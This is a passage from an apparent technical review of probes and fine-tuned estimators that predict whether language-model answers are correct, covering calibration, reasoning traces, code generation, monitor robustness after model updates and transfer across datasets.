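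The frozen probe alone beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required the adapter, and LoRA + Prompt did best there. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods, and more data helped less after about 5,000.

Fine-tuning may help less than this comparison suggests, because the frozen probe used only the last layer. Orgad and colleagues usually got better results from middle and later layers at the exact answer tokens. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes at the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B with and without an adapter, and the adapter raised the AUROC for detecting invented entities in long texts only from 0.87 to 0.90.

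Kapoor and colleagues also penalised the adapter for changing the model's next-token probabilities. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the fine-tuned one and $M$ their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gives one token 80% and another 20%, and fine-tuning changes this to 40% and 60%, the penalty is 0.086. Averaged over the six models, adding it cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. In this set-up the original weights write the answers, so the measured benefit is a better calibrated estimate. A system that writes with the adapter switched on also needs some such limit to protect the answers themselves.

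### New subjects, formats and models

The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on those subjects as on others. When trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, it also beat a frozen probe trained on open-ended questions. The frozen probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no code. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems, which were checked against test cases. The baseline asks a model that hasn't been fine-tuned whether its answer is correct.

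| Model | Solved | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, baseline | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking for all three models, though the result in the first row depends on two correct programs. Calibration improved for only one model, and an ECE of 0.214 is still poor.

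To test what the estimator learns, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so the labels depended only on the question. This estimator did about as well as the frozen probe and clearly worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. It had evidently learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, while the full method also used the answer.

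The estimators also worked on other models' answers. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B itself did, which suggests that one model could be trained to predict the correctness of many models' answers.

A user study tested whether people use such scores. The 181 participants each answered 60 multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, and most saw a confidence score beside its answer. They followed the model more often when a fine-tuned estimator's score was high, and mostly ignored scores drawn at random. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy. Participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could judge the model's reliability without a score. The benefit might be larger where people get no such feedback.

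### One set of weights for answering and judging

*HARISSA* keeps the adapter on while the model answers, which avoids the second pass. The researchers used rank-16 adapters in the attention layers to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 4B on its own graded answers. Temporary linear heads at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer supplied the error signal. After training, they discarded these heads and fitted new logistic regressions to the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

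The table shows the AUROC of the probe read after the answer and the share of questions the model got right. "Direct" means the model answered without a long reasoning phase.

| Questions and mode | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | Right, frozen | Right, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.716 | 0.840 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.812 | 0.818 | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.680 | 0.759 | 63.0% | 63.6% |
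| MedMCQA, reasoning | 0.716 | 0.746 | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| BBH, direct | 0.752 | 0.914 | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| BBH, reasoning | 0.852 | 0.928 | 89.1% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning helped most on direct answers and hardly at all on MedQA answers that followed long reasoning. The paper's headline gain of 0.12 on MedQA matches the gain on direct answers alone, while the average over direct and reasoned answers is 0.07. Accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points, but the model could still have gained some right answers and lost about as many others.

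The complete system answers directly first and reasons at length only if the probe gives that answer a low score. It got 85.7% of MedQA questions right, at 33.0 seconds per question. With a frozen model and newly fitted probes, it got 83.2% right at 36.5 seconds. Part of this 2.5-point loss may come from the reasoned answers, which were 1.3 points less accurate without fine-tuning. On MedMCQA the loss was 5.5 points, but the frozen version reasoned much less and took 7.9 seconds per question instead of 38.4, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

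### Turning a probe's score into a stated confidence

Because a probe can't be used through a text-only interface, Xi and colleagues trained models to state the probe's score themselves:

1. Have the reasoning model write 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, each with a stated confidence from 1 to 100.
2. Score each response with a probe at the last token before the answer.
3. Replace the stated confidence with the probe's score, wherever it appears in the response. For the wrong answer "York", 85 became 66.
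4. Use a second language model to reject responses whose wording no longer fits the number.
5. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, with extra weight on the final confidence score.

The answers stay unchanged, including the wrong ones, because the purpose is to teach confidence. The results below are for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

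| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
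| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Without the replacement in step 3, the ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all of the improvement. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final number directly on correctness, ranks answers better than the models trained on the probe's scores. But when ConfTuner's responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, it differed from the final number by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained models.

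The third row is surprising, because the share of right samples estimates the model's success on a training question more accurately than the probe's score does. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on the model's hidden state. The share of right samples also reflects variation that the hidden state doesn't capture, which the model can only memorise question by question. In support of this explanation, a hybrid label that kept the probe's ranking of the training examples but took its values from the sample shares achieved about 70% of the improvement in ECE on the other sets. The trained model also has the probe's weaknesses, such as high confidence in mistakes that the model repeats.

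Rescaling may fall short partly because stated confidence measures something other than the chance that the answer is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the hidden-state direction that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one that controls stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04. Perpendicular directions can still give related scores, however, when the entries of the hidden state vary together. The study corrects stated confidence by steering the hidden state until the confidence the model states matches its internal estimate.

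Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also uses a probe as a teacher, but leaves both the language model and its stated confidence unchanged. A correctness probe first scores hidden states from after the answer. A ridge regression (a linear regression with an L2 penalty) then learns to predict that score $t_i$ from the state before the answer, by minimising

$$\sum_i (\hat c_i - t_i)^2$$

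The AUROC figures are averages over five open-weight models.

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor probably outperforms the ordinary probe because it trains on scores such as 0.8, which are less noisy than labels of 0 or 1. Kale reports that distillation beats the ordinary probe with as few as 25 examples. But the teacher was trained on the full set of roughly 1,000 labelled answers, so the distilled predictor indirectly used far more than 25 labels.

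### Forecasts and the reasons given for them

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model already fine-tuned to predict news events. The model reads news articles, reasons, and gives a forecast with a probability. On 3,020 forecasts, a probe and the stated probability ranked right and wrong forecasts about equally well (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had about half the expected calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% were right only 70% of the time. The probe was trained on outcomes, so some of its advantage might disappear if the stated probabilities were rescaled using the same outcomes.

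For two general models not trained as forecasters, the probes also ranked forecasts better, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783 compared with 0.669 and 0.691. Some of the reasoning the probes read already contained the answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the ranking advantage remained clear for only one model.

They also removed one article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. The hidden states therefore often reflected an article's influence when the written reasoning did not.

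A probe can still be useful after a model has been trained to state its confidence. In a separate test on competition mathematics, after Qwen3-8B was trained this way, a probe read just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative. The rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, though, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143.

### When the model changes again

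Updating a model after a probe is trained can move its hidden states away from those the probe learned from. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and personal data, and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update to two models. Compressing the weights to lower precision lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a compressed model in 54%. Aligning the new hidden states with the old ones, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it.

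After a model is updated, a probe can still rank examples well but need a new threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes cases in which refitting the probe changed its AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. Refitting doesn't always fully restore the ranking. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, reinforcement learning on code lowered an unchanged probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached only 0.792.

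None of these three studies tested correctness probes, whose labels can also become outdated when the model is updated. An update doesn't change whether a request is harmful, but it can change which questions the model answers correctly. If further training teaches the model medical facts it lacked, questions it can now answer are still labelled as failures. Aligning the hidden states can't correct these labels, so someone has to grade the updated model's answers.

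## Predicting correctness during long reasoning and in code

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it gives its final answer, and a probe can read a hidden state at any of them. The probe may also have more than one answer to assess. The model may reach an answer, try another method and replace it, so one piece of reasoning (a trace) can contain both right and wrong answers. The length of the trace also helps predict correctness, because models write more on hard problems and sometimes run out of tokens.

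### Answers along the way

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the answers that six open-weight models reached during their reasoning. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. Split the trace into paragraphs, and start a new section wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer that each section reaches, if there is one, and compare it with the reference.
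3. Merge each section that has no answer with the nearest one that does. Each resulting chunk has one answer and one correctness label.
4. Store the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

One of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, produced about six chunks per problem on MATH, and 77% of those chunks ended in a correct answer. Probes on this model had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. Across all six models, the probes' ECE was mostly below 0.1 and never above 0.14. The researchers tried both linear probes and small neural networks. A linear probe was among the ten best designs in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

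They also trained a probe on hidden states from the end of each paragraph, before the chunk's answer was complete. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points below that a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10 points below halfway through and 5 points below just before the end. But if about 77% of the answers are right, calling every answer right is about 77% accurate, so these accuracies are weak evidence. AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk, which is better evidence that the signal grows.

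A system can use a probe like this to stop the reasoning early. It checks each answer in turn and keeps the first whose score exceeds a threshold. If four successive answers score 0.55, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 selects the third. On 500 MATH problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 88.6% accurate with its full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% with similar token use.

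Zhang and colleagues simulated early stopping by cutting finished traces. They compared thresholds on the test problems themselves, so a threshold chosen in advance might perform slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about correctness but fail to use it efficiently. This model may also waste tokens because it learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long traces, including their repeated checks.

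### After four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested how early a probe can predict whether the final answer will be correct. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined the spread of the next-token probabilities with the length so far reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

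Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe is probably relying on the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half.

The length limit may also have helped the probe. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. The model got about 620 problems wrong in all. If most unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting which problems need more than 512 tokens.

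The probe performed worse later in the traces because the mix of problems changed. The model finishes easy problems first, so the traces still running at token 256 come mostly from hard problems, whose outcomes are harder to predict. Within each difficulty group, the probe's performance stayed nearly constant. A fair comparison between early and late positions therefore has to use the same problems at both.

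### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for several of these clues. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The main task was to answer logic questions with True, False or Unknown, and a program computed the correct answers.

In Kirin's earlier test, the probe used all the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". A later check showed that 56% of the responses with a readable answer stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore have been evaluating an answer already in the text instead of predicting whether a later one would be correct.

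The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of each response and excludes responses that state an answer within them. Kirin chose this cutoff without looking at the correctness labels. It is the longest cutoff at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. Because every response supplies 48 tokens, the number of tokens read cannot reveal whether the answer is correct. The test used 412 responses, 45 of them wrong.

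| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features (probabilities of the 48 tokens) | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF classifier, reading the text | 0.641 |
| Length of the question and of its proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, reading the text | 0.770 |

The probe performs much better than the surface features but about the same as DeBERTa, a text encoder whose only input is the question and the same 48 tokens. That tie depends on how responses with more than one final answer are labeled. When Kirin marked the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

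Question difficulty explains much of the probe's success. Kirin generated another 1,164 questions, all with long proofs, and gave the baseline six facts about each question along with the token probabilities. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain was −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. If the model answers a question four times and gets it right three times, those answers form three pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Kirin's probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. The baseline scored 52%, and guessing would score 50%.

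The hidden states therefore reflect something about the particular attempt, but so does the text, since the TF-IDF classifier chose correctly in 75% of the same pairs. The probe and the classifier may both be detecting haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came first in 185, and the probe was right in 76% of those but only 52% of the rest. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, neither clearly above chance.

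Kirin also used a probe on complete responses to choose one of four responses to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong responses, the probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the response contained a final-answer line, picked a right one 35 times. On 26 of the 39 questions, every response with a readable answer was right, so avoiding the others was enough to succeed. When every response had a readable answer, the probe picked a right one on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

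The early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which finished answers to trust when added to a baseline that already included how well the four samples agreed. Its advantage is that it can be used before the samples are finished.

Information about answer quality also became easier to read with each pass through the repeated layers. A probe at layer 8 ranked prepared and sampled answers from other datasets, and its top choice was among the best answers 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance. Similar probes also worked on a standard transformer, so the signal does not depend on looping.

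### Failures that a calibrated probe misses

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied which wrong answers a probe fails to detect. They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, then restarted each failed trace from various steps. At each of these steps, the model wrote 8 or 16 fresh continuations, called rollouts. The share that ended correctly estimates $V_t$, the chance of success from step $t$. The best chance still ahead in the trace is

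$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A trace counts as recoverable at step $t$ if $V_t^*$ is above 0.1. Suppose the success rates at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0 and 0. Then $V_t^*$ is 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the trace becomes unrecoverable at step 4. If $V_0^*$ is 0.1 or less, the failure is a capability gap. If the trace stays recoverable to the end, it is a near miss.

The correctness probe reads the hidden states of all steps so far. It had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models and an ECE of at most 0.024. The table shows how often it scored a wrong answer 0.5 or higher at the end of the trace.

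| Kind of failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Became unrecoverable partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Even a well-calibrated probe can miss errors like these, because it still gives some wrong answers high scores. The high miss rate for capability gaps resembles Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes often miss trivia mistakes that a model repeats. But the probe is just as likely to miss traces that became unrecoverable partway, even though starting again could fix many of them.

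The order of the miss rates depends on how the probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states but used rollout success rates as labels for the wrong traces. For Qwen3-8B, the original probe scored a trace that became unrecoverable higher than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new probe. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

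The text again contains much of the ordinary correctness signal. A classifier that used eleven features of the trace, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

Finding the step where a trace became unrecoverable was harder. These steps usually come late, so always choosing the point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace works fairly well. For Qwen3-4B, this rule came within two steps of the correct step in 46.9% of cases. Probes trained to find the step averaged 46.3% and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes was 2.6 points more accurate than the rule under one training setup but showed no clear gain under the other.

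Each label depends on at most 16 rollouts per step, so the labels may be too noisy to show what the hidden states contain. For about half of the traces, the researchers also read the final step's hidden state from a token in an earlier step. Each rollout could use only 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces, so some "capability gaps" may be problems that just need longer reasoning.

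### Is the program right?

Tests can label programs as correct or incorrect, but one wrong line can make an otherwise good program fail. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on programs from four open-weight models. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder, which received short instructions for the BigCodeBench tasks.

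| Token the probe reads | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.863 | 0.646 |
| First token of the code | 0.880 | 0.593 |
| Last token of the code | 0.903 | 0.684 |
| Last token of the response | 0.900 | 0.675 |

On LiveCodeBench, most of the signal is present before the model writes any code, as in Di Cicco's question-only study. On BigCodeBench, the best single-token probes for the four models reached only 0.64 to 0.73. Probes that read the hidden states of all the code tokens in order beat the best single-token probe in only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and probes that read only the ends of lines did so in three.

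Moving a probe between benchmarks usually lowered its score. Probes trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Klassert reports the score from the best token choice for each of these tests, so the figures are slightly optimistic. Changing the subject within BigCodeBench, such as from web tasks to cryptography, lowered scores by at most 0.02 on average.

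Klassert also tried to locate the faulty lines. To get labels, Klassert had another language model repair each failed program with as few edits as it could, and labelled the changed lines as faulty. In a manual check of 100 programs, the labels matched the real fault in nearly 90%. Among programs already known to be wrong, the three lines ranked most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting.

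That figure needs a comparison with chance. Among Qwen3-Coder's known-faulty programs, 42% of lines had a fault label. If the faulty lines were spread evenly over the programs, three lines picked at random would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. The true chance level is lower because programs that needed large rewrites contain many of the faulty lines. For GPT-OSS-20B, only 17% of lines were faulty, and the same calculation gives 43%.

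### Is the model's verdict right?

A model can also judge its own program, and its verdict is right when it rejects a faulty one. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested predictors of whether the program is correct and of whether the verdict is correct. They showed Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B their own programs, asked for a one-word verdict, and read the hidden state just before it. The models judged poorly, with verdicts that were right 57% to 74% of the time when averaged over good and faulty programs.

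The researchers tested ordinary linear probes and a method that first looks for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. It learns six directions, stored in a matrix $R$, and copies the values along them from one program's hidden state $h_s$ into another's, $h_b$:

$$h_b' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the first program's verdict on the second. A "value probe" then reads only the six numbers $R^\top h$. The table shows AUROCs for the same programming language and for a new one, averaged over Python, C++ and Java. For predicting whether the program is right, confidence is the probability the model gave to "yes". For predicting whether the verdict is right, it is the probability the model gave to its actual verdict.

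| Model and predictor | Program, same | Program, new | Verdict, same | Verdict, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| GPT-OSS, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| GPT-OSS, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| GPT-OSS, value probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

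For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe loses much less performance than the ordinary probe when the programming language changes. Six random directions do much worse, so the gain doesn't come just from using fewer numbers. But for GPT-OSS, the ordinary probe is better in all four columns. For GPT-OSS programs in a new language, the model's confidence does as well as the probe and needs no labelled examples.

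Changing the benchmark worsens predictions about verdicts more than predictions about program correctness. When Campos and colleagues moved Qwen3-Coder's ordinary probe from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, its score on verdicts fell to 0.480, and in the other direction it fell to 0.516. For program correctness, the corresponding scores were 0.656 and 0.697.

This may be because models make different kinds of mistakes on the two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of GPT-OSS's programs passed the tests but it accepted only 45%, so most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of correct programs. On BigCodeBench, it accepted incorrect programs almost as often as it rejected correct ones. Signs that a problem is easy suggest a correct program on both benchmarks. They can therefore also suggest a wrong verdict on LiveCodeBench without doing so on BigCodeBench.

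Predictions about programs also depend heavily on the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only the problem had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one that read the hidden state just before the verdict. Among programs for the same problem, the second probe scored only 0.553, and one at the last token of the code scored 0.620. For GPT-OSS, the corresponding scores on programs for the same problem were higher, at 0.772 and 0.781, but they fell to 0.609 and 0.623 when the programming language changed. Even for GPT-OSS, then, the probes would be more useful for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing among several programs.

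## Transfer to new tasks, domains and models

Suppose a probe has learned from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Someone may then use it in four kinds of new situation:

- New questions of the same type. The probe scores answers to trivia questions it has not seen, as in an ordinary in-distribution test.
- A new dataset. The questions still ask for facts but come from another source, such as biomedical papers, so the subjects, the wording and the share of right answers all change.
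- A new skill. The model now does arithmetic or judges film reviews, and makes different kinds of mistakes.
- A new model. The task may be the same, but the hidden states come from a different network.

Papers often use "out-of-distribution" for any of the last three. Stacey and colleagues surveyed probe papers published since 2024 and found no two that tested on the same combination of new datasets. About 54% of the papers tried only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline. This helps explain why some papers report that probes transfer well and others report that they fail to transfer.

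### Ten datasets tested against each other

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all ten. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most scores were above 0.5, which looks like evidence for a general signal of correctness. But the scores are not ordinary AUROCs. They are

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\; 1-\text{AUROC})$$

A probe that ranks right answers above wrong ones only 30% of the time has an AUROC of 0.3, but this measure gives it 0.7. The researchers wanted to include cases where the signal reverses on the new dataset, because the same direction still separates right answers from wrong ones. But a user without labels can't know that the signal has reversed, so they would trust the wrong answers.

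The measure also can't fall below 0.5, so a value slightly above 0.5 is not evidence of transfer. On a test with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, random scores would get about 0.55 on average.

A more informative comparison is with an untrained baseline, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of its exact answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline on new datasets, so most of their apparent transfer required no access to hidden states.

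Most of the exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a film-cast dataset, which all test factual recall, and among three datasets that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. They could not explain why transfer between trivia and arithmetic was asymmetric. The question-only direction in *No Answer Needed* also transferred to new facts but failed on mathematical word problems.

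### Angles between probes

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, so one can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results use the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer.

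Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and worked well on each other's datasets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well the probe transferred was 0.59.

The paper calls a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. This model's hidden state has 3,584 dimensions, and random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 are therefore much more similar than chance would produce. The correlation also explains only about a third of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues treat the angles as the cause of the poor transfer, but similarity between tasks could produce both similar directions and good transfer.

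Even a cosine of exactly 0 doesn't prove that two probes use different information, since the entries of the hidden state can vary together. With the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

In the earlier example of hidden states with two entries, a probe that uses only $h_1$ is at right angles to one that uses only $h_2$, but among answers with the same label, their scores have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{2 \times 2.5}$, or 0.89.

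A second comparison in the paper has the same problem. Azizian and colleagues trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and most pairs of these probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used. When several entries contain the same information, this penalty may keep one of them for one dataset and a different one for another.

Direct tests of transfer provide better evidence. The researchers combined the directions learned from six datasets in the way that worked best on the seventh, but the result still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset. So the six directions together did not contain everything that the seventh probe used, though all seven tasks may still share a weaker signal. The researchers also probed only the last layer and one 75% of the way up, and other work has found better transfer from middle layers.

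### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the probe's design. For each test dataset, they trained probes on that dataset, a mixture of other datasets, one other dataset for the same task, several datasets for a different task, or one dataset for a different task. The tasks were question answering and summarisation. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

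They measured performance by the prediction-rejection ratio. One discards answers in order of estimated risk and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect orderings:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

AlignScore, the entailment-based score, measures answer quality here. The results below are averages over three sets of short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SATRMD measures how far a hidden state lies from those of training examples. HUQ-SATMD combines a similar distance with the probability of the answer. The method in the last row uses only the probability the model gave to its whole answer and requires no training.

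| Method | Same dataset | Mixture of others | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| UQ head | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
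| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best probes beat the answer's probability by 0.06 on the dataset they were trained on. After any shift, the answer's probability beats every trained method except HUQ-SATMD, which is 0.02 better when trained on a mixture. For Gemma-2-9B, the answer's probability beats HUQ-SATMD too.

The middle-layer SAPLMA probe scored higher when trained on several summarisation datasets than on a single question-answering dataset (0.35 versus 0.26 for Llama, and 0.30 versus 0.11 for Gemma). Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than similarity to the test task. But each score comes from one training run. When the researchers repeated the different-task training five times for one test set, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, so small differences in the table mean little.

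On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 on the dataset it was trained on to between 0.03 and 0.12 after a shift. Using the answer's probability instead was no better than chance there.

Stacey and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time, using three datasets and both models.

| Design | Same dataset | Mixture of others | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
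| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| UQ head's design, middle layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Linear probe, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Using the middle layer instead of the last adds 0.06 on the training dataset and 0.30 on the other task, so testing only on the training dataset would miss most of the gain. Layers near the middle also transferred best in five of six models, while a small Qwen model did better with later layers.

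The same pattern holds for the choice of token. All the probes in the table use the average hidden state over the response. A probe that used only the last response token scored almost as well on the same dataset, at 0.57, but only 0.09 on the other task. The comparison did not include the exact answer tokens.

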